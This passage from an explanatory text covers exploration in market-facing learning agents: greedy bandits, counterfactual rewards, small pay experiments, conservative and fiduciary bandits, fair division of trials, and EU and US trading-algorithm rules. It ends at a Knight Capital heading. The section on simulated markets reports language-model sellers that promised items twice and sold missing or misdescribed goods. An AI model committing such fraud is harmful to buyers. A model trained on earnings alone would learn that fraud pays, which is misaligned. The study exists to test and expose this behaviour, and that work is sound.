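A greedy agent never explores, so it never gives a customer a worse-looking option to benefit later customers, but it can get stuck on a bad choice. Suppose an app costs nothing to copy, and 100 − 5p of every 100 shoppers buy it at a price of p dollars. The seller earns the most at $10, where 50 copies sell for a total of $500. Based on misleading early data, the agent estimates sales at 80 − 3⅓p, which makes $12 look best. Both formulas give 40 sales at $12, so actual sales match the agent's estimate and it keeps charging that price. For every 100 shoppers, the seller loses $20 and the shoppers lose $90 compared with a price of $10.

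In *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits*, Slivkins, Xu and Zuo (2025) call a false but self-confirming model like this a decoy. They prove that if a problem has a decoy, a greedy agent with one early observation of each option has some chance of getting stuck forever. The chance may be very small, but almost every problem they study that lacks customer features has a decoy.

Changes in the market can get the agent out of the trap. Suppose each copy of the app starts to cost the seller $2. The agent's formula now makes $13 look best, so it raises the price, as it would even if it weren't trying to learn. After 10,000 shoppers it expects about 3,670 sales but gets about 3,500, a gap too large to be chance. The agent can work out the true formula from this result and the earlier sales at $12, and it cuts its price to $11, the best price at the new cost. This works only if demand doesn't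 change at the same time. If costs always rise in December, the agent may mistake the effect of Christmas for the effect of its price.

Raghavan and colleagues prove a general result for an agent that chooses among options described by features, such as a plumber's distance, hourly rate and experience. They assume that:

- the expected result is a weighted sum of the features, with the same weights for everyone
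- every feature of every option varies at random from case to case, at least slightly
- the agent updates its estimates in batches, which must be longer if the features vary less.

Under these conditions, the data from greedy choices can replace the data an exploring agent would have collected. If a job is halfway between two earlier jobs in every feature, the average of their results is an estimate of its result. Averaged over the possible weights, the greedy agent's regret is therefore close to that of any other algorithm on the same problem. Under some further technical assumptions, it grows no faster than about T^(1/3) over T users. For a million users, T^(1/3) is 100, compared with 1,000 for the usual √T, but both figures leave out constants that can be large. The T^(1/3) bound is proportional to 1/ρ², where ρ is the size of the random variation, so cutting the variation to a tenth makes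 the bound 100 times larger.

The harm that one group's presence can do to another also nearly disappears. The greedy agent's minority regret is close to the lowest that any algorithm could achieve, whether that algorithm served the minority alone or everyone. No algorithm could achieve this in the two-bridge example, where each route used exactly one bridge and data about one bridge was no help in predicting the other.

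### Checking for variety

An operator can check for variety by calculating the smallest eigenvalue of the features' covariance matrix, which measures how much past cases vary in the direction they vary least. For two features with a positive correlation r, such as a job's size and its distance from the plumber, each scaled to have a variance of 1, the smallest eigenvalue is 1 − r. At a correlation of 0.9 it is 0.1, and the agent needs ten times as many jobs to learn how the two features' effects differ as it would if the features were uncorrelated. At a correlation of 1, the agent can't learn the difference from any number of jobs.

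The check has to cover the cases the agent will see for each option. Bastani, Bayati and Khosravi (2017), in *Mostly Exploration-Free Algorithms for Contextual Bandits*, study a model in which each option has its own weights. They require that, whatever the agent currently believes, the customers for whom it would choose an option still vary in every direction. With two options, this is enough for a greedy agent to learn about as fast as the best agents that explore.

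An operator can use their Greedy-First algorithm without knowing in advance whether the condition holds. It starts greedy and keeps testing whether its estimates are improving fast enough. If an option hasn't been tried on varied enough cases, the algorithm switches to a standard exploration method, or the operator can drop that option. The algorithm therefore runs deliberate trials on people only after ordinary business has failed to provide the information.

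Pricing has a similar fallback. *On Dynamic Pricing with Covariates* (2021) describes a rule by Keskin and Zeevi that changes the planned price only if it is too close to the average of past prices. The minimum distance shrinks in inverse proportion to the fourth root of the round number. If it starts at $1, it falls to 50 cents by round 16 and 10 cents by round 10,000.

Bastani and colleagues cite a test by Bietti and others in which the greedy algorithm had lower regret than a wide range of bandit algorithms on more than 400 of 524 public datasets. The datasets came from fields such as medicine, language and sensors, so the result is weak evidence about markets in which rivals react. Hummel and McAfee found that in advertising auctions, changes in competition can provide much of the variety in data that a learner would otherwise get by exploring.

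Natural variety does little to help a newcomer who differs from everyone else in a way the features don't capture. If a new plumber's skill is unrelated to distance, rate or experience, an agent can't learn about it from other plumbers' jobs, and a greedy agent that starts with a low estimate never hires the newcomer. Slivkins and colleagues also find that greedy learning usually fails if the agent knows only that similar options give similar results and has no formula that connects dissimilar ones.

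Nor does greedy learning keep prices down, since two greedy pricing agents that start at a high price may both stay there.

### Exploring in private

Sometimes an agent can take the action that looks best and calculate what another action would have earned. Researchers developed this method for large teams of agents with a shared goal, where one agent's trials can mislead all the others. *CLEANing the Reward* (HolmesParker, Taylor and colleagues, 2014) calls this problem exploratory action noise. An agent can't tell whether a bad result came from its own choice or from other agents' random trials, and it may learn to depend on those trials. *Counterfactual Exploration for Improving Multiagent Learning* (Colby, Kharaghani and colleagues, 2015) reports a test in which each agent took a random action 10% of the time while learning. Afterwards, the group did best when about 10% of its agents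 kept acting at random, and did worse when none did.

CLEAN rewards (Coordinated Learning without Exploratory Action Noise) remove the live trials:

    private reward = result if this agent alone had acted differently
                     − actual result

HolmesParker and colleagues tested this on a congestion problem in which each agent decides how much to contribute to a total, x. The group's payoff is

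    payoff = x × exp(−(x − 175)² / 175²)

so it rises with the total up to a point and then falls. With 1,000 agents, CLEAN rewards came close to the best possible payoff and did five times as well as the next best method.

The weakness is that each agent assumes the others' contributions will stay the same. Suppose contributions total 300 and an agent that contributes 5 gets a payoff of 180. It calculates that contributing nothing would raise its payoff to 184. If 40 such agents all stop contributing at the same time, the total falls to 100 and the payoff to 83. Sellers would have the same problem if their agents all privately decided to cut stock, and buyers would face the shortage.

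The calculation also requires the payoff formula and everyone's actions, which agents rarely know. Colby and colleagues let each agent estimate the payoff instead:

1. Every agent takes its best-looking action.
2. The system announces the group's payoff.
3. Each agent updates its average payoff for the action it took.
4. It compares its estimates for a random alternative and a default action, and uses the difference as its private reward.

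In three tests with 1,000 or 2,000 agents, estimated rewards achieved 94% to 98% of the performance of exact CLEAN rewards. In another test they achieved only 75%, and an older method that let agents explore openly did better. Each agent had fewer possible actions in that test, so random trials did less damage and errors in the estimates mattered more. In a few cases the estimates beat exact rewards, because agents with different estimates didn't all switch at once. An agent that has never taken an action has no data on it, only the starting value in its table.

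An agent can sometimes use a market's rules to calculate what a different action would have produced. Suppose an ad auction has one slot, all ads have the same click rate, and the winner pays the second-highest bid. If the platform publishes the bids, an advertiser that bid $1.00 and lost to a bid of $1.20 can work out that $1.30 would have won at a price of $1.20. A seller that posts prices learns less. A shopper who buys at $12 would presumably also have bought at $10, and one who refuses at $12 would also have refused at $14. But the seller can't tell how many of those who refused at $12 would have paid $10, so without testing other prices, it can calculate only limits on its sales at those prices.

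Private exploration is therefore most useful to a platform that knows its own rules and can rerun them. The platform can calculate what would have happened to the same bids or rankings under different rules, but not whether participants would have submitted different ones.

### Making very small changes

A platform that needs live data can vary prices or payments slightly for everyone at once. *Experimenting in Equilibrium* (Wager and Xu, 2019) studies a platform that sets the pay of many independent suppliers, such as drivers. Each day the platform adds a small amount to the pay of a random half of them and subtracts the same amount from the rest. The total number of people working barely changes, so the test hardly disturbs the market.

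Suppose 100,000 drivers normally earn $20 a job and half of them work on a given day. The platform offers $20.50 to one half and $19.50 to the other, and 51% and 49% of them work. A driver whose own pay rises by $1 is therefore 2 percentage points more likely to work. But if everyone's pay rose by $1, more drivers would compete for the same jobs, which would put some of them off. Wager and Xu correct for this with

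    response to a general rise = individual response ÷ (1 + s × m)

Here s is the percentage rise in the number of drivers working for each 1% rise in pay, before the extra competition has any effect, and it is 0.8 in the example. The other number, m, is the percentage fall in work per active driver when the number of active drivers rises by 1%. The platform gets m from its knowledge of how it assigns jobs. If m is 0.5, the true response is 2 ÷ 1.4, or about 1.4 percentage points. An ordinary test that ignored the feedback would overestimate the effect by 40%.

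The platform's cost grows with the square of the change. Drivers offered more are slightly more likely to work, so the average pay per job ends up just above $20:

| Change in pay | Platform's extra cost per job | Loss per job to a driver offered less |
|---|---|---|
| $1.00 | 4 cents | $1.00 |
| 50 cents | 1 cent | 50 cents |
| 25 cents | ¼ cent | 25 cents |

Halving the change cuts the platform's cost to a quarter but only halves the loss to a driver who is offered less. When Wager and Xu claim that experiments are nearly free in large markets, they mean for the platform. Drivers' losses roughly balance other drivers' gains, and each driver gets a new random draw every day, so most differences even out over time.

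Wager and Xu show that as a market grows, the change can shrink almost as fast as 1 divided by the square root of the number of suppliers. With 100 times as many suppliers, the platform might make the change one-sixth as large. The cost per supplier would then be 1/36 as high, and the total cost would be less than three times as high. In a market with only 1,000 drivers, chance alone typically moves the gap between the two halves by about 3 percentage points a day, which would hide the 2-point effect in the example.

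The usual alternative is to change everyone's pay from day to day, but unless the changes are large, a good result caused by rain can be mistaken for the effect of a pay rise. Under Wager and Xu's assumptions, total regret from the small changes grows only with the logarithm of the number of days, compared with at least the square root for market-wide changes.

In their simulation, the platform started with a payment of 30 and varied it by 0.5 in either direction. The payment soon settled at about 17, close to the most profitable level for the platform. A supplier could therefore lose 0.5 per job during a trial, and about 13 per job once the platform had learned it could pay less.

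The method works only if people affect each other through something the platform can measure, such as the total number of drivers, and only if they respond to lower expected earnings in the same way whatever the cause. Wager and Xu give vaccination as a case where it fails, because knowing the direct effect of vaccinating one person isn't enough to work out how much that person gains when others are vaccinated. The method also fits poorly in a market with three large sellers, since each may respond to a particular rival's price instead of to average conditions. Because the method follows the slope of profit near the current price, it can miss a better price further away if profit has more than one peak.

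*Treatment Effects in Market Equilibrium* (2021) uses similar small price changes to estimate how a treatment affects a whole market. It warns that larger market-wide price experiments would harm customer experience too much.

### Learning from past records

An operator can use past records to learn from trials that customers have already gone through. Suppose an older system charged a random 10% of shoppers $15 and the rest $10. The sales at $15 show roughly what the operator would earn by charging everyone that price. If the old system never charged $15, the operator would have to assume a demand formula to estimate those earnings. If it charged $15 only when demand was high, an estimate based on those sales would be too high.

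Operators should record the probability with which an agent chose each action, along with the result, so that a later agent can reuse the data even if it follows a different policy. Estimates of how the new policy will perform still assume that customers and rivals will behave as they did before, which is less likely after a large or lasting price change.

### Practising in simulated markets

An agent can make mistakes in a simulated market without harming real people. In *BazaarBench*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) built a second-hand market in which language models buy and sell for imaginary users. They ran three markets of 100 agents for 30 simulated days and saved the results. They then restarted copies of each market, giving 20 of the agents different instructions or a different model, and ran them for another week.

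Under ordinary instructions, all five tested models tried to promise the same item to several buyers. The platform did not reserve an item when a seller accepted an offer, so these double promises could go through. Adding sales targets and deadlines raised the number of agreed deals from 1,457 to 1,921, and every model made more double promises. When the instructions told agents to exploit other traders, 33.4% of sellers' agreed deals went through despite a missing item or an overstated condition, up from 15.4%.

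Average weekly earnings rose from $20 to $33 per agent under the hostile instructions, mostly from sales of items the sellers never had. An agent trained in this market with earnings as its only reward would be rewarded for fraud. A training simulator has to record buyers' losses and include them in the reward, or the agent may also commit fraud in a real market. Wang and colleagues ran each combination of market, model and instructions only once, so small differences between models could be due to chance.

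### Why rivals are hard to simulate

Karten, Crow and Jin (2026), in *Agent Bazaar*, show how much a simulated market depends on who runs the competing firms. Five firms sold the same product for up to a year, and each customer compared three of them and bought from the cheapest. Karten and colleagues ran the market three times with each of three language models:

| Model running all five firms | Firms that went bankrupt | Average price as a multiple of unit cost |
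|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 87% | 3.42 |
| GPT 5.4 | 67% | 3.69 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 1.94 |

The Gemini and GPT firms undercut each other until most had failed, and the survivors then raised prices. Every market had the same rules and customers, so an operator who tested a pricing agent against only one of these models could misjudge its effect on rivals and buyers. Lee's simulations, which also used language models, produced lasting high prices in several markets and few signs of destructive undercutting.

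Giving customers more choice made bankruptcies more common. When customers compared all five firms, more than 65% of the firms went bankrupt with every model, even when all five had instructions to keep prices above cost. This might not happen in a real market, where owners could stop an agent that was losing money.

The order in which competitors arrive can also change the result. *Evaluation of Agents under Simulated AI Marketplace Dynamics* (Kim, Salemi and colleagues, 2026) simulated users who chose among question-answering AI systems and returned more often to those that had answered correctly. Against the same six competitors, the Qwen3 system received 58% of the questions in the second half of the simulation if it had been there from the start, but 36% if it arrived halfway through. The exact shares mean little with only ten simulated users, but an operator who starts every simulation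 with an empty market will miss this effect.

Market rules are often public, and past sales show how customers respond to familiar prices. Rivals' reactions are harder to predict because the relevant data may not exist until the agent does something new. Suppose two shops each sell 100 units a day at $10, and each unit costs them $6, so each makes $400. If one cuts its price to $9 and the other doesn't react, the first sells 150 units and makes $450. If the other matches the cut, the first sells 105 and makes $315. The cut raises expected profit only if the chance of a match is below 37%. If the rival matched one of three earlier cuts, those three cases are far too few to tell whether the chance is below that threshold, and the rival may have bought new software since then.

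A real competitor might also learn to take advantage of the agent's habits. Karten and colleagues trained a small model in their simulator that did better than all the larger models they tested, but it trained against a fixed copy of a language model, which couldn't learn those habits. An operator can reduce this risk by testing the agent against several kinds of rival, including some that learn, and rejecting any policy that does serious harm in any test. Good results in every simulation would justify a cautious live trial but not a full launch.

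Q-learning agents are slow to learn to keep prices high, which happens to protect buyers. Simulation also removes this protection, because an operator can run the whole trial phase before the agent sets a price for a real customer. If competing sellers train their agents in the same simulator, the agents may already be able to keep prices high when they enter the real market. An auditor should therefore ask which rivals an agent trained against and what prices they reached, even if the operator has never run a trial on a real shopper.

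## Capping each participant's loss and dividing the burden

Even an agent that has practised in simulation will make some bad choices once it deals with real customers. Its operator can write a limit on the resulting losses into the learning rule, so that the agent checks the limit before every trial. If the limit covers only the operator's losses, it may do nothing for customers.

### A floor under total earnings

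Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, consider a company that wants to test new versions of its website but can't afford to lose more than 10% of its revenue at any point. They require that

    total expected reward after t rounds ≥ (1 − α) × t × μ₀,   for every t

Here μ₀ is the average reward of the baseline policy and α is the share of it that the company is willing to lose. The amount by which the left side exceeds the right is the agent's budget for trials. Their algorithm, Conservative UCB, works as follows in each round:

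1. For every option, calculate a range that very probably contains its average reward.
2. Pick the option whose range has the highest upper end, as UCB does.
3. Add up the lower ends of the ranges for all past choices and this one, and subtract the required total.
4. If the result is zero or more, take that option. Otherwise, use the baseline.

Suppose the usual page earns 50 cents per visitor, α is 10%, and the agent's only initial information about a new page is that it can't earn less than zero. After 100 trials, the results show that the new page earns at least 40 cents per visitor.

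| Visitors so far | Latest visitor sees | Earnings the agent can count on | Required total | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Usual page | $0.50 | $0.45 | $0.05 |
| 9 | Usual page | $4.50 | $4.05 | $0.45 |
| 10 | New page | $4.50 | $4.50 | $0 |
| 20 | New page | $9.00 | $9.00 | $0 |
| 1,000 | New page | $490.00 | $450.00 | $40.00 |

At first, the agent can show the new page to only one visitor in ten. The 100 results raise the value it assigns to all its past trials, and the budget rises to $40. Each further trial now uses only 5 cents of it, so the agent could show the new page to the next 800 visitors in a row.

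The floor adds regret of order KL/(αμ₀), where K is the number of alternatives and L grows with the logarithm of the number of rounds. Halving α doubles this added regret. In long runs, the added regret becomes a small part of the total, which in the worst case grows roughly with the square root of the number of rounds. A simpler method, which builds up the whole budget before running any trials, can multiply regret by about 1/(αμ₀), or 20 in this example. Wu and colleagues prove that no algorithm can avoid added regret of order K/(αμ₀) in the worst case, even one that has to meet the floor only at the end. The added regret is small when the baseline is close to the best option.

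These results assume that each option's average reward stays constant. If the alternatives' rewards can change arbitrarily, as they might when rivals react, the bound on the penalty grows with 1/(αμ₀)², which is 400 here. Wu and colleagues don't know whether a better algorithm could reduce it.

*Conservative Dueling Bandits* (2026) uses simulations to measure how much regret a performance floor adds when the learner sees only which of two items a user prefers. One algorithm with a floor never fell below 99.1% of the baseline's total and had 1.39 times the regret of its unconstrained version. Another had 2.69 times the regret of its unconstrained version, but the unconstrained version started at 86% of the baseline and stayed below the floor for about 190 rounds. Never exploring led to 2.5 to 3.5 times the regret of the algorithms with a floor.

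### What the floor leaves unprotected

The floor applies to the learner's own reward. In the shop that normally charges $5.00, with profit as the reward and α at 10%, every 1,000 shoppers at the usual price add $95 to the budget. The $5.50 trial adds $495, so it would allow more trials even though it cost shoppers $462.50. Subtracting the shoppers' loss from the reward still leaves $887.50, which is above the required $855, so the shop would need a separate floor for shoppers.

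A floor on the total also lets the agent concentrate losses on a few people. After 10,000 visitors to the usual page, the budget is $500, enough to show a page that earns nothing to 1,111 visitors in a row. If the reward measured how useful the page was to visitors, all 1,111 could get nothing from it. *Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits* (2026) uses a stricter constraint that applies to each round:

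    expected reward this round ≥ (1 − α) × baseline reward this round

*Multi-Agent Stage-wise Conservative Linear Bandits* (2025) applies the same kind of limit to several agents and notes that it allows "no free exploration". An agent can't offset a bad round with past earnings, so it needs some reason to expect an option to do nearly as well as the baseline before trying it. A shop that knows its sales at $5.00 could probably try $5.05, but not an unfamiliar product.

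A percentage limit also allows larger losses as the market grows. For a million visitors, 10% of the usual earnings is $50,000. *Three Worlds for the Price of a Logarithm* (2026) instead limits the expected total loss to an amount that grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds. A limit that never grows can prevent useful learning altogether. *Learning Safely Without Knowing the World* (2026) points out that if a bandit learner is guaranteed never to lose more than a constant against one fixed action, its worst-case regret against other actions grows in proportion to the number of rounds. A baseline that already gives every option some chance of being chosen can avoid this.

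Sometimes a percentage limit only spreads the same loss over a longer period. In the k-swap auction, for example, limiting each incumbent advertiser's loss to 10% of its profit would nearly double the number of searches in the trial without reducing the incumbent's total loss.

Going back to the baseline may not undo the damage. *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) warns that trials can lead to situations where even the baseline policy performs badly. For example, if a price cut starts a price war, the old price will no longer earn what it used to.

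### An offer at least as good as the default

Bahar, Ben-Porat and colleagues (2019), in *Fiduciary Bandits*, protect each person separately. In their model, a recommender such as a navigation app serves one person after another, and everyone has a default option they would choose without it. The recommender may use a lottery to decide what to recommend, as long as

    sum over options of (chance of the option × its expected reward)
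        ≥ expected reward of the default

Both sides use all the information the recommender has at that point. The lottery lets the recommender learn because a promising untested option can offset an unpromising one.

Suppose there are three routes, each with a fixed reward that one trip reveals. The default is equally likely to be worth any whole number from 0 to 30, the second route from 0 to 20 and the third from 0 to 10, so their averages are 15, 10 and 5. The first person takes the default. What the recommender can do next depends on the result:

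- If the default is worth 5 or less, the recommender can test either of the other routes.
- If it is worth 8, the recommender can test the second route, or use a lottery with a chance of at least 60% for the second route and the rest for the third, since 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 5 = 8.
- If it is worth more than 10, no lottery over the other routes is good enough, and learning stops.

The last case happens about 65% of the time. If the default is worth 11, nobody will ever find out whether the second route is better, even though there is a 43% chance that it is.

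When the default is worth 8, always testing the second route first would be a mistake. There is a 43% chance that the second route is no better than the default, which would leave the recommender with nothing to offset the third route's low average. The lottery gives the third route a 40% chance of being tested first, and the recommender can still test the second route afterwards.

The full algorithm has four steps:

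1. Give the first person the default.
2. Give each of the next people a lottery over untested options, planned to produce the best final result, until an option beats the default or no lottery meets the condition.
3. If an option has beaten the default, combine it in a lottery with each remaining option that might be better still, until someone has tried them all.
4. Give everyone else the best option found.

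In the third step, suppose the default is worth 8 and the second route turns out to be worth 9. A lottery with a 25% chance of the third route is worth exactly 8, so it takes four people on average to test it.

How much this guarantee reduces the average reward varies widely. With 30 options and rewards from 0 to 30, an unconstrained recommender would in some cases eventually give people about 19 times as much on average. But if every option's reward is evenly spread over the same range and the default is only slightly better at the outset, the guarantee lowers the average reward by at most an eighth. Bahar and colleagues also consider a stricter version, in which every option in the lottery must have an expected reward at least as high as the default's. This protects the person who would otherwise draw the third route and expect 5 instead of 8, but it rules out more trials, and in some cases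 it cuts the average reward to less than a sixth of what the lottery version achieves.

Planning the lotteries can also take too much computing time, because the work roughly doubles with each extra option. *Efficient Individually Rational Recommender System under Stochastic Order* (Bahar, Ben-Porat and colleagues, 2025) gives a much faster method for cases where the unpromising options have a clear ranking.

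The guarantee depends on the accuracy of the recommender's estimates. The app store that assumed far too high an install rate for new ads could have met the condition by its own estimates while showing people ads they didn't want. The guarantee also doesn't cover others the recommendation affects, such as Plumber B, who lost a place on the page.

A price test can meet the lottery condition without an estimate of demand. Suppose the shop gives each shopper an equal chance of seeing $4.50 or $5.50 instead of $5.00. Someone who would buy at $5.00 gains 50 cents at the lower price and loses at most 50 cents at the higher one, while someone who wouldn't buy at $5.00 can only gain. No shopper is worse off on average, and the shop pays for the test, since its profit falls from $950 to $920 per 1,000 shoppers. The stricter version of the condition would allow only price cuts. Both versions would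 also stop the shop from charging everyone $5.50 afterwards, which removes much of its reason to run the test.

### Dividing trials between groups

When several groups benefit from the same trials, the operator also has to decide which group should bear the loss. Baek and Farias illustrate the problem with two groups and three options, whose average rewards are 0.4, 0.5 and 0.8. Group A can use the first two options, and group B can use the first and third. The agent has to try the shared 0.4 option often enough to learn that it isn't the best for either group. Each time it does, it gives the option to someone in group A, who loses 0.1 in average reward, or someone in group B, who loses 0.4.

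If the agent needs 1,000 trials, total regret is 100 when all of them fall on group A and 250 when they are split evenly. A rule that minimises total regret therefore places nearly all of them on group A, which already has the worse choice of options. UCB does this without any instruction to treat the groups differently. Whenever the shared option's score rises above 0.5, someone in group A tries it and its bonus shrinks, so the score hardly ever reaches the 0.8 at which group B would try it. Baek and Farias prove that, in the long run, the group whose best option is worst gains nothing from sharing data.

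They propose dividing the trials by a bargaining rule that John Nash published in 1950. The rule compares each group's cost with what it would lose by learning alone. With normally distributed rewards, the number of trials a group needs is proportional to 1 divided by the square of its gap. The gaps are 0.1 and 0.4, so group A needs 16 times as many trials as group B. If A needs 1,000, B needs 62.5, and on their own they would lose 100 and 25. If they share results, the same 1,000 trials are enough for both. Let q be the share of trials that B runs. Then

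    A's gain from sharing = 100 − 100(1 − q) = 100q
    B's gain from sharing = 25 − 400q

Nash's rule maximises the product of the gains, 100q × (25 − 400q). The product is zero when q is 0 or 6.25%, and highest halfway between, at 3.125%. Nash proved that only this rule meets four conditions:

- No other division would help one group without hurting another.
- Groups in identical positions gain equally.
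- Changing the units of one group's gains doesn't change the division.
- Removing a division that nobody would have chosen doesn't change the result.

Blanchard and Goyal (2025), in *Collaborative Min-Max Regret in Grouped Multi-Armed Bandits*, aim instead to make the largest loss of any group as small as possible. With the same 1,000 trials, this means giving both groups the same loss. The possible divisions compare as follows:

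| Division | Trials by A | Trials by B | A's loss | B's loss | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each group learns alone | 1,000 | 62.5 | 100 | 25 | 125 |
| Lowest total loss | 1,000 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Nash's rule | 968.75 | 31.25 | 96.9 | 12.5 | 109.4 |
| Equal losses | 800 | 200 | 80 | 80 | 160 |
| Even split of trials | 500 | 500 | 50 | 200 | 250 |

Group B would do better to leave and learn alone under either of the last two divisions. Nash's rule keeps B from leaving but barely helps A, which still bears 89% of the loss. The rule treats what each group would lose alone as a fair starting point, even though A's loss alone is high only because its options are poor.

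Baek and Farias's algorithm for applying the rule, PF-UCB, works like this:

1. From the results so far, estimate each group's fair share of the trials of each option.
2. List the options that currently have the highest UCB score for some group.
3. When a person arrives, give them an option from the list if their group has run no more than its share of that option's trials.
4. Otherwise, give them the option that looks best for them.

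The price of fairness is the share of the savings from shared data lost by dividing the trials fairly. In the example, total savings fall from 25 to 15.6, a loss of 37.5%. In 500 randomly generated problems for each number of groups, the median loss ranged from 7.3% with three groups to 1.5% with fifty. In problems built so that one group had access to every option, the median was between 33% and 52%.

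Baek and Farias also tested the rule on data from about 5,700 patients who took warfarin, a blood thinner whose correct dose varies widely. They fitted a model that predicts whether a low, medium or high dose is right for a patient, and used it to calculate how much each group would lose in the long run while an algorithm learned the doses. The losses are multiples of the logarithm of the number of patients:

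| Racial group | Learning alone | Lowest total loss | Nash's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 25.6 | 1.9 | 0.0 |
| B | 74.8 | 5.6 | 25.4 |
| C | 78.6 | 71.1 | 54.0 |
| All patients | 179.1 | 78.6 | 79.4 |

Minimising the total loss leaves group C with nine tenths of it. Nash's rule raises C's savings from 7.6 to 24.6, mostly by reducing group B's, and lowers total savings by less than 1%. When Baek and Farias divided patients by age instead, patients under 70 saved 18% more under Nash's rule, and total savings fell by about 6%. These calculations assume that the fitted model is correct.

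Blanchard and Goyal's algorithm, Col-UCB, lists the options that might still be best for some group, then spreads trials of them as widely as it can while limiting every group's estimated loss per round. The limit tightens as evidence accumulates. The benefit of working together depends on how much the groups' options overlap. Four groups that share all their options each have about half the worst-case regret they would have alone, while groups with no options in common gain nothing.

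Both approaches assume that the learner and the groups share the goal of getting everyone their best option. A seller looking for the most profitable price doesn't share that goal with shoppers, so dividing its trials fairly among them wouldn't stop it from raising the price for all of them.

### The price of protecting early customers

A fair division between groups can still leave the first people in each group with poor results. Sarkar, Dutta and Chowdhury (2026), in *Price of Fairness in Bandits*, treat every round as a different person and replace the average reward with a measure that gives more weight to low ones:

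    welfare = ( average of 1/mᵗ^q over all people t )^(−1/q)

Here mᵗ is the reward that person t can expect before the agent makes any random choices, and a higher q means stricter fairness. If one person expects 0.1 and another 0.9, the ordinary average is 0.5, but welfare is 0.18 when q is 1 and 0.14 when q is 2.

Sarkar and colleagues prove that with k options and T people, the worst-case shortfall in welfare is of order √(k/T) when q is at most 1, ignoring logarithmic terms. The order is the same for the ordinary average, so moderate fairness adds almost nothing to the shortfall. When q is above 1, the shortfall is of order √(k^q/T), and no algorithm can do better. If q rises from 1 to 2, the agent needs roughly 100 times as many people to reach the same shortfall with 100 options, but only about three times as many with three options.

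Their algorithm, UCB-HARE, reaches this limit as follows:

1. Put the options in random order, and plan to test those near the front more often.
2. Group people in pairs, and use a coin toss to decide which of the two gets the scheduled test.
3. Give the other person the safest option found so far. If no option has yet proved better than zero, give them the scheduled test too.
4. Once every option has enough data, switch to UCB.

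In one simulation, 195 of 200 options were worth 10 and the other five were worth between 200 and 1,000. An older method that tested all the options equally kept people's expected reward at about 25 throughout its trial phase. Under UCB-HARE, the expected reward rose in steps as the agent found safer options.

The model assumes that no option has a negative average reward. The assumption might hold for treatments already screened for safety. It fails if an operator measures rewards as gains over the present policy, because any option worse than that policy then has a negative average reward.

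### Which guarantee suits which market

| Guarantee | Who it protects | Where it fits best | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Floor on total reward | The operator, or each regular participant with a separate floor | Advertising auctions | Losses can come all at once |
| Floor in every round | Whoever's reward the floor covers | Small changes to posted prices | The agent can't test unfamiliar options |
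| Default for each person | One-time customers | Recommendations, and price tests centred on the usual price | Learning may stop early |
| Nash's rule | Groups that could learn alone | Platforms serving known groups with the same aim as the operator | The worse-off group may still bear most of the loss |
| Smallest worst loss | The group that loses most | Services that groups can't easily leave | Some groups may lose by taking part |
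| Strict fairness over time | People who arrive early | Services with few options, all safe | The price rises steeply with the number of options |

A floor on each advertiser's total profit makes sense in an auction where the same advertisers return thousands of times, because later gains can make up for early losses. *VCG Mechanism Design with Unknown Agent Values under Stochastic Bandit Feedback* (2020) shows that even then, the guarantee can depend on how someone takes part. In one version of its auction-like mechanism, participants who submit bids never lose money overall, but those who only report how much they benefited after each round can expect to lose up to order T^(2/3) over T rounds.

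Losses are harder to cap on matching platforms, because a trial that leaves one client no worse off can still change other clients' matches, as Cleo's request did for Ada and Ben. A per-person guarantee would have to cover every client whose match changes, and payments between partners could make up for some of the remaining losses.

An operator can also combine guarantees. In the shop, the lottery between $4.50 and $5.50 protects each shopper on average and reduces profit by only 3.2%, well within a 10% limit. But the agent can't predict that reduction at the start. People who buy at $5.00 will also buy at $4.50, but possibly nobody will buy at $5.50, so the guaranteed profit is only 24 cents per shopper in the lottery. To stay above its profit floor until the first results come in, the agent would have to charge six or seven shoppers the usual price for each one it enters in the lottery.

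## Staged release, exposure limits and stopping rules

The guarantees in a learning rule depend on the agent's estimates and code being correct, so an operator also needs limits outside the agent that still hold when either is wrong. The most developed examples come from securities trading.

### How trading firms must release an algorithm

In the EU, the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2016) requires investment firms to take these steps:

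1. Test the algorithm in an environment separate from live systems, to check that it does nothing unintended and doesn't contribute to disorderly trading.
2. Get approval from a person whom senior management has designated.
3. Before release, set limits on the number of securities and other instruments the algorithm trades, the price, value and number of its orders, the positions it builds up and the number of trading venues it uses.
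4. Monitor it in real time, with alerts within five seconds of a problem.
5. Be able to cancel any or all orders that are still waiting to trade, at once and on every venue.

The limits should be cautious even if the algorithm has already worked well on another venue. Firms must also cap how many times a strategy can repeat. When a strategy reaches the cap, the system switches off until a designated employee turns it back on.

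A test environment is separate only if the agent can't reach real people from it. Firms also have to test again after a substantial update, which is difficult with an agent that updates itself after every sale. ESMA, the EU's markets regulator, addressed this in non-binding guidance in February 2026 (ESMA, 2026). It says firms should consider new tests after changes such as retraining a machine learning component, and warns that small recalibrations can add up to a large untested change. ESMA sets no numerical threshold, but an operator could choose one, such as a 2% average gap between the agent's prices and those of the last tested version. An agent whose prices rose 0.3% a week would reach that gap in seven weeks.

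### The American rule

The US market access rule, *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011) in the Code of Federal Regulations, covers brokers that trade on an exchange or give customers access to one. It says less than the EU regulation about how to release an algorithm:

| | EU regulation | US market access rule |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | Separate from live systems | Not specified |
| Limits at release | Instruments, orders, positions and venues | Not specified |
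| Orders the firm must block | Those beyond limits on price, value or volume, and excessive messages | Those beyond limits on price or size, apparent duplicates, and any that would exceed a credit or capital limit |
| Emergency cancellation of all orders | Required | Not specified |
| Regular review | Yearly, with senior management's approval | Yearly, with the chief executive's certification |

The main EU and US requirements appear unchanged as of late 2026. ESMA's guidance explains the EU regulation without amending it. In June 2026, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) proposed repealing Rule 611, which protects investors from trades at worse prices than other venues display. According to Morrison Foerster's *SEC Proposes Landmark Rollback of Core Regulation NMS Requirements* (2026), the proposal would also amend the market access rule where it refers to Rule 611. In the 2011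 text, that reference is in an exception for brokers that route orders for exchanges, so the credit and capital limits would probably stay. Lyudvig (2026), in *SEC Eyes Sweeping Market Reforms*, reports that changes to Regulation NMS, which includes Rule 611, could come in early 2027.

### What went wrong at Knight Capital

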